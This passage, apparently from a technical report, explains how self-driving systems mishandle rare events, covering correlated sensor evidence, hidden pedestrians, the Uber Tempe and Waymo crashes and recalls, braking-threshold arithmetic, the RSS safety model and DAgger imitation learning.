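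A false alarm of this kind usually causes a needless slowdown. The same mistake is more dangerous when the frames show nothing. If the filter treated ten frames without a glimpse of a person as independent, it would reduce the probability that someone is there to about 1 in 9 billion. But if the van's wheel is blocking the view of the person's feet, it does so in all ten frames, and the true probability stays near 1 in 5,000. The filter's estimate would be far too low because it had counted the same blocked view ten times.

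The usual remedy is to include the common cause in the state. A filter with an extra variable for "there is a bag under the van" or "the wheel hides this spot" can then give later frames little weight. This helps only with causes that the designer thought of or that the network learned to represent. A cruder method is to count evidence again only after the car has moved far enough to change its line of sight.

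### What a network with memory learns

An end-to-end controller with a memory can learn something similar to a Bayes filter without having one built in. A recurrent network computes its new memory from its old memory, its last action and the new observation, much as a Bayes filter computes its new belief from its old belief, the last action and the new observation. If good actions depend on past events, training rewards the network for retaining information about them, even though it is not explicitly taught to represent beliefs.

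Lambrechts and colleagues tested this in small artificial worlds. In one, the agent learns at the start whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end of a corridor, and has to remember it for at least 50 steps. They trained five types of recurrent network by reinforcement learning and estimated how many bits of information about the true belief each network's memory contained. Both this amount and the reward grew during training. Complete knowledge of the belief would have required about 6.7 bits, and no network with less than 5 achieved the maximum reward.

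They then added variables that had no effect on the reward. During training, the memory lost information about these variables and gained information about the useful ones. This saves capacity, but it can also remove information about rare dangers that barely affect the average reward, as compressing a single image can. The memories also contained less information about the belief when the agent acted more randomly than it had learned to.

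Transformers look back over past inputs directly instead of carrying a single running memory, but they can lose other information. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes small transformers in which inputs have less influence the further back they are. A child who ran behind the van four seconds ago still matters, even though that was forty decisions ago. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) examined 45 trained networks and found an internal signal that recorded which way the evidence pointed but not how many pieces of evidence there were. A driving network with this defect would treat one glimpse like two, although the right probability is 7.4 per cent after one glimpse and 86.5 per cent after two.

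It is hard to tell from a network's behaviour whether it holds a belief at all. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) points out that a model might predict well using only the most recent inputs. Researchers therefore often try to read the correct belief from the network's internal numbers with a simple linear formula. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), this worked almost perfectly after training, with an R² of at least 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match. But R² was already at least 0.83 before training, so a high score alone is weak evidence that a network has learned to filter. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) compared its trained network with control networks and found a real but noisier version of the best possible belief. These experiments used mazes, artificial sequences and text, so they show how a driving network might fail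 but don't measure how often.

### How driving networks lose hidden road users

Papais and colleagues provide more direct evidence from testing SparseDrive, the published planner that Guo and colleagues also examined, on road users who had passed out of view. It scored 0 for detecting them, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In one example, the planner stopped tracking a road user who had gone behind another vehicle, then planned a path across that road user's future position.

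The training labels were largely responsible. The usual nuScenes labels leave out road users who return no lidar or radar signal, and the usual scoring counts reporting one as an error. Training therefore rewarded the network for dropping road users once they stopped returning a signal. Papais and colleagues filled in the missing labels by interpolating or briefly extrapolating each road user's movement, which raised the number of labelled boxes from 932,000 to 1.33 million. They also added a component to the network that carries earlier detections forward without using the new image.

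| Version | Detection score for hidden road users |
|---|---|
| Original network, usual labels | 0 |
| With the memory component, usual labels | 0 |
| Original network, added labels | 0.021 |
| With the memory component, added labels | 0.126 |
| Complete new system, added labels | 0.249 |

Neither change achieved much without the other. The complete system scored 0.421 on visible road users but still far lower on hidden ones. Its planned paths on recordings were slightly closer to the human driver's, with an average error of 0.54 metres compared with 0.61. On 600 difficult samples, the reported collision rate fell from 0.163 to 0.08 per cent, but 0.163 per cent of 600 is about one sample, so the fall is very weak evidence of safer driving.

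The system also has gaps that matter for rare failures. It keeps track only of road users it has already detected, so it cannot account for a child who was already hidden behind the van when the car arrived. The added labels assume roughly continuous movement and leave out sudden stops and turns behind an obstacle. When a road user stays hidden for a long time, its remembered position can become badly out of date.

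Other researchers start by working out who could be in the hidden space. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) considers only hidden vehicles that are consistent with what the car has already observed. If the first 40 metres of a side road were empty two seconds ago, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h cannot now be closer than about 12 metres to the junction. The method then searches the remaining possibilities for the one that would cause the car the most trouble. *Don't double it* (2026) warns that planning for the worst case everywhere can cause deadlocks in dense traffic and make a car dangerously unpredictable to others. Its model predicts whether a hidden road user is likely to be a car, a pedestrian or a bicycle, which gives a planner more information than a single worst case.

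### The Tempe crash

A system can also lose information about someone its sensors have detected. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the sequence of events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

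| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
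| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. A single position gives no direction of travel, so after most changes the software predicted that the woman would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough for a new track to form, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

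A Bayes filter would treat the type of object as one more uncertain part of the state. If c is the type, the forecast is

P(next position) = Σ P(c) P(next position | c, past positions), summed over all types c.

Reclassifying the object as a vehicle or a bicycle then changes only the weights P(c). The past positions remain, and several seconds of them would have shown the object moving steadily sideways towards the car's lane.

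The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid a collision within its braking limits. It then delayed braking for a second, as Uber had designed it to do to prevent false alarms. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

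Uber later changed the software to keep an object's track when its classification changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation, the new version identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation does not show how much of the improvement came from keeping the track, because the company had changed other things too.

### The towed pickup in Phoenix

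In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup straddled the centre turn lane and the traffic lane beside it. A Waymo car approaching from behind hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, and nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes both collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup, which led the software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly.

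Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) adds that the fault arose when the wheels on the towed vehicle's rearmost axle were turned sharply, so that it did not follow directly behind the vehicle pulling it. Vehicles usually move roughly in the direction they point, and towed vehicles usually follow the one in front. A forecast learned from ordinary traffic would probably assign a low probability to a pickup doing neither. This explanation is plausible, but Waymo hasn't published the motion its software predicted. In terms of the filter, the sensors may have measured the pickup well enough while the predict step used the wrong transition probabilities.

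The second collision resembles the problem of correlated frames, because two cars with the same software do not make errors independently. Once the first had misjudged the pickup, the second was likely to do so too. If two independent drivers each misjudged such a pickup once in 1,000 encounters, both would do so once in a million. Waymo began installing a correction nine days after the collisions and finished on 12 January 2024. The recall covered 444 vehicles.

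### More data or a different view

Engineers divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what a model has learned, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even if the model knows every probability exactly, because the observation does not determine the answer. Waymo could reduce its uncertainty about towed vehicles by adding examples and correcting the forecast. More data would reduce uncertainty about the van only up to a point.

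If a fleet has passed 1,000 vans and found one person, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. After a million vans and 1,000 people, the estimate is accurate to within about 6 per cent. Those records also show that close to 200 of every million vans with no glimpse of a person hide someone, but even records from a billion more vans would not show which ones.

A different view would reduce the number of missed people. Suppose that from a metre further out, the camera detects 95 per cent of the people it missed from the first position. That number then falls from 200 to 10 per million vans. A second camera elsewhere on the car or a message from another vehicle could have a similar effect. "Irreducible" therefore refers only to what these sensors can detect from this position. Some uncertainty would remain with any number of cameras. If another driver has not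 yet decided whether to turn, the car has no intention to detect and can only wait for the decision.

A single probability does not show whether the uncertainty comes from a blocked view or from a lack of experience. A controller may put the chance of a pedestrian behind a parked van at 1 in 5,000 after seeing millions of similar vans, or because it has never encountered such a street. Engineers can collect more examples of an unfamiliar street, but if the uncertainty comes from the van, they have to improve the sensors' view or change how the car drives.

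### Checking whether the probabilities are right

A forecast is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 10 per cent happen 10 per cent of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts forecasts into groups of similar probability and computes

ECE = Σ (nᵢ/N) |fᵢ − pᵢ|,

where nᵢ of the N forecasts fall in group i, pᵢ is their average probability and fᵢ is how often the event actually happened. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) uses a Bayes filter to estimate whether another driver is about to change lanes. Even before correction, its models had a calibration error of less than 10 per cent, and the best had less than 6. The paper suggests that they did well because they are much simpler than standard deep-learning models, so the figures may flatter larger networks.

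*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) says that the calibration of motion forecasts has received far less attention than methods for estimating their uncertainty. Many forecasts place a Gaussian around each future position. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, note that researchers often don't check whether a region that should contain the true position 90 per cent of the time does so. The paper adds this requirement to the training objective and reports more reliable confidence levels and better planning on scenarios from recorded data.

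Another method, conformal prediction, uses past errors to enlarge the predicted region until it contains the true path at a chosen rate. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) applies it to highway traffic. But the chosen rate is an average over all cases. A region with 95 per cent coverage could contain the true path in every ordinary scene and miss it in every scene of a rare type, if that type made up no more than 5 per cent of the total. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) tries to adapt its estimates to different driving scenarios, which should help with scenarios common enough to measure separately.

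The van problem barely affects average calibration error. Suppose a controller assigns zero probability to a hidden pedestrian whenever there is no glimpse of one. Its calibration error on those vans is 0.02 percentage points, far below the error in the lane-change study, yet it has assigned zero probability to all 200 people who are there. More test data would not necessarily expose the mistake. *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* (2025) measures calibration on Argoverse 2, which contains 250,000 recorded scenarios. If every scenario included a van like this, about 50 would hide a person whom the camera had missed. Unless that person later stepped out or another camera had a view behind the van, the space would be recorded as empty and the forecast of zero would be scored as correct.

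## Choosing a speed and a manoeuvre when the estimate may be wrong

A controller can perfectly estimate the probability that a pedestrian is hidden from view and still hit one, because it has to choose a speed before its sensors can show whether anyone is there. The right speed depends on that probability, on how bad a collision would be, and on how bad braking would be when no one is there.

### When to brake

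Let p be the probability that someone is about to be in the car's path, H the harm of hitting that person and B the harm of braking needlessly. B includes the delay, the jolt to passengers and the chance that the car behind fails to stop. If braking prevents the collision, driving on has an expected harm of pH and braking has an expected harm of (1 − p)B. Braking is therefore better when

pH > (1 − p)B, which is the same as p > 1/(1 + H/B).

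If hitting someone is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is about 0.1 per cent, and if it is 10,000 times as bad, about 0.01 per cent.

The probability that someone was behind a parked van was 7.4 per cent after a glimpse of feet and 0.02 per cent without one. If we assume for now that anyone behind a van will step out, a car using a ratio of 1,000 brakes only after a glimpse. In a million vans it brakes 10,790 times, 800 of them for a real person, and drives past the 200 people its camera missed. At a ratio of 10,000, even 0.02 per cent is above the threshold, so the car brakes at every parked van. This protects those 200 people but adds 989,010 needless stops, about 4,900 for each person protected.

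Most people would accept far more than 4,900 needless stops to save a child. But very few people behind vans step out at the worst moment. If one in 1,000 does, the chance of a collision at a van with no glimpse of a person is about 1 in 5 million, and braking at every van makes sense only if a collision is at least about 5 million times as bad as a needless stop. Reasonable people could disagree about that ratio, and driving data cannot settle it, because it is a judgment about how much delay and discomfort to accept to save a life.

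Many learned controllers contain no explicit figure for the ratio. A controller trained by imitation learns whatever ratio the recorded drivers acted on, and one trained by reinforcement learns it from the penalties in the reward. Uber made the choice by hand when it gave its Tempe test car a one-second delay before emergency braking.

A car can also slow down slightly instead of braking hard or carrying on at the same speed. Slowing from 25 to 20 mph for the 30 metres around a parked van adds about two-thirds of a second to the trip and doesn't jolt anyone. Because this is much less disruptive than an emergency stop, it is worth doing at a much lower probability that someone is behind the van, even though it prevents only part of the harm. This is why careful drivers ease off beside parked vans and brake hard only when they see feet underneath one.

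### How fast a car can go and still stop

Suppose the controller needs 0.3 seconds to detect a person and start braking, and the car then slows at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. At a speed of v metres per second, it needs

0.3v + v²/(2 × 7) metres

to stop. Setting this equal to the distance at which someone emerges gives the highest speed at which the car can avoid that person by braking. For someone who emerges 2 metres ahead, it is about 8 mph. For someone 5 metres ahead, it is just under 15 mph.

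| Speed before braking | Distance needed to stop | Impact speed, person 5 m ahead | Impact speed, person 2 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 mph | 2.0 m | None | None |
| 10 mph | 2.8 m | None | 7 mph |
| 15 mph | 5.2 m | 4 mph | 15 mph |
| 17 mph | 6.4 m | 10 mph | 17 mph |
| 20 mph | 8.4 m | 15 mph | 20 mph |
| 25 mph | 12.3 m | 23 mph | 25 mph |

The car on the residential street was doing 40 km/h, or 25 mph. If the child steps out 5 metres ahead, the car covers two-thirds of that distance before the brakes take effect. Better software could shorten the delay, but even with no delay the car would need almost 9 metres to stop. A small reduction in speed helps much more at the lower speeds in the table. For a person 5 metres ahead, slowing from 17 to 15 mph cuts the impact speed from 10 mph to 4.

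A car that never exceeded 8 mph beside parked vehicles would avoid nearly all of these collisions, but few people would ride in it and other drivers would overtake it, sometimes dangerously. At any useful speed, the car accepts some risk from what it cannot detect, even if its belief is perfect. The risk is tiny for one car, but a fleet takes it many times. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). If each trip passed 20 vans like those in the example, the fleet would pass 10 million a week, and 2,000 of them would hide someone the cameras had missed. If one in 1,000 of those people stepped out just in front of the car, that would happen twice a week. These rates are invented, but they show how a fleet can regularly meet an event that a human driver may never meet in a lifetime.

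Steering can reduce the risk too. If the car passes the van a metre further out, a child running at 3 m/s takes a third of a second longer to reach the car's path, and the camera can detect the child sooner. In the example, though, passing further out brings the car closer to the oncoming cyclist, so the controller has to weigh the two risks.

### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), draws on video from the school and the car. It describes five vehicles queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front. Early accounts had instead said that she ran out from behind a double-parked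 SUV. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

Waymo says its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to its peer-reviewed model. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) reports both claims. The NTSB confirms the initial speed but gives no impact speed.

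At 7 m/s² of braking, an extra delay of only 0.3 seconds accounts for the gap between 6 and 14 mph. An attentive person could easily be that much slower than a computer, so Waymo's claim about reaction time is plausible. But the company describes a human "in this same situation", which appears to mean one who was already doing 17 mph. If so, the comparison covers only how quickly each driver brakes once the child is visible, not whether a careful human would have chosen a lower speed beforehand.

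The US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is examining that choice. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) opened an investigation five days after the crash into whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" given that it was near a school at drop-off time, with young pedestrians around. NHTSA also planned to examine how Waymo's system is meant to behave in and around school zones, including whether it keeps to posted limits. HotHardware's *Waymo Robotaxi Hits Child Near School, Triggering Federal Probe* takes this to mean that regulators doubt whether 17 mph was responsible, whatever the limit.

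The car was well within the 25 mph limit posted at the point of impact, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier, or 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. With the same delay and the same steady braking, a car doing 15 mph would have stopped before reaching the girl. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so stopping from 15 mph takes a distance proportional to 15² = 225, while slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes one proportional to 17² − 6² = 253. This holds at any steady braking rate, and at 15 mph the car would also have travelled less far during the delay. But the calculation uses Waymo's approximate speeds, and a slower car would have reached that point at a different moment.

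This arithmetic alone does not show that 17 mph was too fast, because it would also favour 14 mph over 15 if the girl had emerged slightly closer, and so on down to walking pace. The case for a lower speed depends on what the car could detect before she appeared. NHTSA lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, which should raise the estimated probability that a child is hidden. If one stopped vehicle in 20 hid a child, instead of one in 1,000, the probability of a hidden child would be about 1 per cent even after the car had glimpsed no one, roughly 50 times the figure for an ordinary van. A controller that treated the street like any other would start from too low a probability, and its quick braking would only partly make up for that.

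NHTSA therefore had good reason to ask Waymo how its cars recognise school zones, determine the speed limit there, and detect and classify children and groups of children. The answers could show whether the software had information that called for slowing down and did not use it, or calculated the risk and rated it acceptable at 17 mph. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports from federal records that this was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child, and two cases are too few to reveal a pattern.

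In March 2026 the NTSB was still investigating the probable cause. A later Straits Times report on a separate NHTSA inquiry, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentions the Santa Monica investigation but gives no outcome.

### Why no controller computes the best plan

The braking threshold applies to a single decision, but a good driver plans several decisions ahead. The POMDP model accounts for how easing off now may keep a stop possible later, and how edging forward may reveal what is behind the van.

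Planning is difficult because a complete plan must specify what to do after every possible series of observations. In a toy version with three actions (go, slow, stop) and two observations (glimpse, no glimpse), a plan five decisions long needs an action at 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 points, so there are 3³¹, or about 600 trillion, possible plans. A plan ten decisions long, which covers one second of driving, has 1,023 such points, so there are about 10⁴⁸⁸ possible plans.

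Good algorithms skip most of these plans, but there are limits to how much this helps. In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best plan over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast general method exists for such problems. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that when the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some plan reaches its goal with more than a given probability.

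These proofs concern the hardest cases, and driving on a street may be easier. The factor γ also makes distant costs small enough to ignore, so an engineer can calculate only a few seconds ahead and accept a known error. But a car has only about a tenth of a second to decide, so engineers use shortcuts, each of which can produce its own kind of rare mistake.

The crudest shortcut is to plan for the most likely state. In a street where the chance of a child behind the van is 2 per cent, the car then drives as if the chance were zero. A better method, called QMDP, works out the cost of each action in each possible state and averages these costs using the belief:

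choose the a that minimises Σ b(s) Q(s, a), summed over all states s,

where Q(s, a) is the total future cost of taking action a in state s if the driver knows the true state from then on. This gives the child some weight. But the method assumes that all uncertainty will vanish at the next step, so it has no reason to edge forward for a better view. It may also approach the van too fast, because its calculation assumes that a tenth of a second later the car will know whether to brake.

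Other planners sample a limited number of possible futures and look for actions that work well across them. If a planner samples 500 futures and the chance of a hidden person is 1 in 5,000, there is a 90 per cent chance that none of them includes that person, in which case the planner chooses a speed for an empty street. As with a particle filter, oversampling dangerous futures helps, but only with dangers the designers have thought of.

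Contingency planning handles the van more directly. The planner looks for one initial manoeuvre, perhaps a second long, that can continue in two ways. The car brakes to a stop if the child appears and drives on otherwise. The initial manoeuvre has to be slow enough that the car can still stop in time, so the car slows down even though there may be no child.

A learned policy can avoid most of this searching on the road because the trial and error took place during training. When the car approaches a van, the policy returns an action almost at once, which is fast enough for driving. But there is no guarantee that the action suits the street ahead. The policy may have learned a good trade-off for ordinary vans but a poor one for a queue of cars outside a school.

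### Assuming reasonable worst cases

A designer can decide which dangers the car must always be able to handle, instead of estimating how likely each danger is. The best-known version of this approach is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. RSS sets minimum distances and prescribes how a car must respond when a distance becomes too short.

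For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B_f),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f is the speed of the front car and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car may accelerate at up to a during that time and then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at no more than B_f. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last gives the distance the front car covers while it stops.

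If the rear car starts at a safe distance and responds correctly whenever the gap becomes too short, it cannot hit a front car that stays within the assumed limits. Further rules cover cutting in, giving way and places with limited visibility. The three authors prove that if every road user followed the rules, nobody would collide. If only one car follows them, others can still hit it, but by the rules' definition it will not be to blame.

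This reasoning helps with rare failures because the rule needs no estimate of how often the front car brakes suddenly. It applies to the first emergency stop in ten million miles in the same way as to any other. It can also check a learned controller by rejecting any proposed path that would leave too little room.

But the guarantee holds only if the assumptions do. Suppose both cars are travelling at 40 km/h, the response time is 0.3 seconds and the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² before it brakes. If both cars brake at 7 m/s², the minimum distance is 4.4 metres. If the designer assumes that the rear car brakes at only 4 m/s² and the front car at up to 8 m/s², the minimum rises to 12.9 metres. Neither distance is enough if the front car hits a fallen tree and stops almost instantly.

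The choice matters even more for hidden pedestrians. Suppose a person can emerge from behind the van at a sideways distance of g metres from the car's path and moves towards it at u metres per second. The car avoids hitting that person if it can stop in time or if its front has already passed. It can always do one or the other if

v ≤ 2 × 7 × (g/u − 0.3).

| Sideways gap | Assumed pedestrian | Highest speed |
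|---|---|---|
| 2 m | Walking, 1.5 m/s | 32 mph |
| 2 m | Running, 3 m/s | 11 mph |
| 1 m | Walking, 1.5 m/s | 11 mph |
| 1 m | Running, 3 m/s | 1 mph |

A car that passes the van with a gap of one metre can do 11 mph if the designer assumes that hidden people walk, but must crawl if they might run. Some children do run, so a designer who chooses the walking figure accepts a risk that the guarantee does not cover. Deciding which assumptions are reasonable therefore still requires a judgement about probability.

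The engineering body IEEE tried to standardise this decision with its standard 2846, published in 2022. The standard sets out the kinds of assumption that a safety model must make about other road users, such as their maximum speed, how hard they may brake and how long they take to respond. It doesn't specify the values, so a company can follow it while assuming that pedestrians never run, but it makes it easier for a regulator to ask about that assumption.

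The RSS proof also takes the positions and speeds of other road users as given, so it covers mistakes in choosing a speed or distance but not errors in perception. If the detector misses a pedestrian or places a vehicle in the wrong lane, the car can follow every rule and still hit someone. Mobileye addresses this by running two separate perception systems, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar, so that both would have to fail at once to cause such a crash. This greatly reduces the risk if their errors are independent, but heavy rain can impair both.

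### The robot that freezes

If the assumptions are too cautious, the car may be unable to move. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). In a dense enough crowd, a planner that avoids everywhere people might go rates every path as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless detours.

A pedestrian who may walk in any direction at 1.5 m/s can be anywhere within 4.5 metres after three seconds, an area of about 64 square metres. Ten such pedestrians, if spread out, could cover 640 square metres, which is more than the 480 square metres in a stretch of street 40 metres long and 12 metres wide. The planner may then find no position that is guaranteed to be safe, although a human driver would get through at low speed.

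Trautman and Krause argue that a planner can freeze even with good forecasts of each person's movement if it assumes that people move regardless of what the robot does. People actually make room for one another. Trautman and Krause propose predicting the movements of the robot and the people jointly, so that the planner can expect a gap to open as the robot approaches. Drivers rely on the same cooperation when they merge into heavy traffic, where a gap that satisfies a strict worst-case rule may never appear.

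Relying on other drivers to cooperate creates a different risk. A controller that has learned to expect other drivers to make room, after thousands of merges in which they did, will occasionally meet one who is looking at a phone and may not. The car can test whether the other driver is yielding by moving forward slowly while it can still stop, which adds a small delay. This works less well on a fast road, where a slow car is itself a hazard.

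### Slowing down for a flood

Slowing down is a good compromise beside a parked van, because it reduces both the chance of a collision and the harm, but a poor one in front of deep water, which can carry away a car that enters slowly. The empty Waymo car that slowed and then entered floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, in April 2026 was swept into a creek, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. In its recall report, Waymo wrote that a car with the defect "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane on a faster road.

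Suppose stopping and finding another route carries a penalty of 10 whatever the depth. If the water is shallow, the penalty is 0 for driving on and 1 for slowing. If it is deep, the penalty is 1,000 for driving on and 900 for slowing before entering. If the probability that the water is deep is q, the expected penalties are 1,000q for driving on, 1 + 899q for slowing and 10 for stopping. Driving on is best if q is below 0.99 per cent, stopping is best if q is above 1.00 per cent, and entering slowly is best only in the tiny range between them. Slowing is still useful as a first step if it gives the car time to examine the water and then stop, but the recalled software could slow and then drive in.

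Waymo has not published how its software weighs these consequences. Its interim remedy was to keep cars off faster roads when flooding was more likely, which amounts to assuming the worst about a whole road. Waymo applied it to every recalled vehicle on the day of the incident by changing its maps and weather rules. NHTSA told the company to describe the final remedy in an amended report (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, letter of 11 May 2026).

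Nine days later, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour. One Waymo car there had to be recovered, and the company said "a handful" of others were held up for a time. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that the flooding began before the National Weather Service had sent a flash flood advisory. Advisories are only one of Waymo's inputs, but a restriction that relies on predicting floods offers little protection when flooding begins before it is predicted.

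Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, rode in a Waymo that got stuck three times on what should have been a 20-minute trip. It first pulled over for safety into a flooded church car park. It then drove into a flooded road at normal speed, which suggests that it had failed to recognise the water or had judged it harmless. In the fault described in the recall report, by contrast, the car detected possible danger and slowed. The third time, under a bridge, Knudsen noticed that cars in the left lane were getting through more easily, but the Waymo chose the right lane, where the water was deeper. The other cars' progress was evidence about the depth, which the sensors could not measure directly. Her account covers only one trip, but it suggests errors both in estimating the hazard and in choosing a response.

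Waymo then suspended service in several cities, including Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. San Antonio had been closed since late April. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026) reported that Atlanta had reopened by the following week. Stopping an entire fleet removes the risk of driving into a flood but also cancels every trip the cars would have made, so Waymo can do it only when it has some warning. When the newspaper asked how a car would respond to flooding not caused by the weather, such as a burst water main, the company did not answer.

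## Training a policy from a finite set of examples

A learned controller gets its speeds and braking thresholds from training, much of which consists of copying good drivers. These drivers seldom drift towards a parked van or enter a junction too fast, so their recordings contain few examples of recovering from such errors. The controller occasionally makes these errors, and then has to act in situations that its training hardly covered.

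### How small errors build up

Suppose the car on the residential street is doing 40 km/h and its heading is wrong by one degree. It drifts sideways at about 19 centimetres a second, so after a second and a half it is nearly 30 centimetres closer to the van than it should be. If few recorded drivers were in that position, the network is less accurate there, and its next steering error may be larger, taking the car even further from the situations in the recordings. Researchers call this compounding error. It is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in use and those in the training data, caused here by the policy's own driving.

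Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. Let T be the number of decisions in a drive, and let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert met. If each decision costs between 0 and 1, the expected total cost J of the learned policy π satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + εT²,

where π_E is the expert's policy. In the worst case, one wrong action takes the car somewhere so unfamiliar that every later action is wrong too. The chance of a first mistake at any step is at most about ε, a mistake can spoil up to T steps, and there are T steps at which it can happen.

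With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, which is ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, the bound allows 10 wrong decisions. If mistakes never led to further mistakes, the expected number would be 0.1. If one mistake made every later decision wrong, the expected number would be about 4.9. An average error rate would not show that, in this case, 90 per cent of the ten-second drives would contain no wrong decisions and the rest would average 51.

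These figures are worst cases, and for T = 1,000 the bound is uninformative because it allows all 1,000 decisions to be wrong. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems do show the quadratic growth. Street driving is not necessarily one of them, because a car 10 centimetres off its line usually has much the same view as one on it, and ordinary recordings contain many small corrections.

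The outlook improves if the policy has an error rate of ε in the situations that it reaches by its own driving. The bound then becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + uεT,

where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the cost just counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1 and the example gives 0.1 extra mistakes instead of 10. A steering wobble on an empty road also has a small u, because an expert would soon recover from it. But if the car is doing 25 mph when a child steps out 5 metres ahead, no expert can recover. The value of u has to cover the worst state that the policy visits, so the better bound gives least comfort about the rare, irreversible errors.

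### Correcting the learner's own mistakes

To achieve a low error rate in the learner's own situations, engineers need examples from those situations. Ross and his co-authors proposed a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects them in rounds:

1. The expert drives, and the engineers train a policy on the recordings.
2. That policy drives, and the expert supplies the action that he or she would have taken in each situation it reaches.
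3. The engineers add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
4. They repeat the second and third steps, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" tests DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off. A linear controller learned to copy a person's steering, choosing how to steer five times a second from a small image of the game. Each lap supplied about 1,000 examples. Under plain copying, more laps by the expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all much alike and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, which adds the expert's corrections for situations the controller reaches while driving, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of training and never fell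 after fifteen.

In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The player trained to copy it often got stuck against obstacles, because no recording showed the expert in that position. With DAgger, the player got stuck during training, the expert supplied the correct action, and the player learned to free itself.

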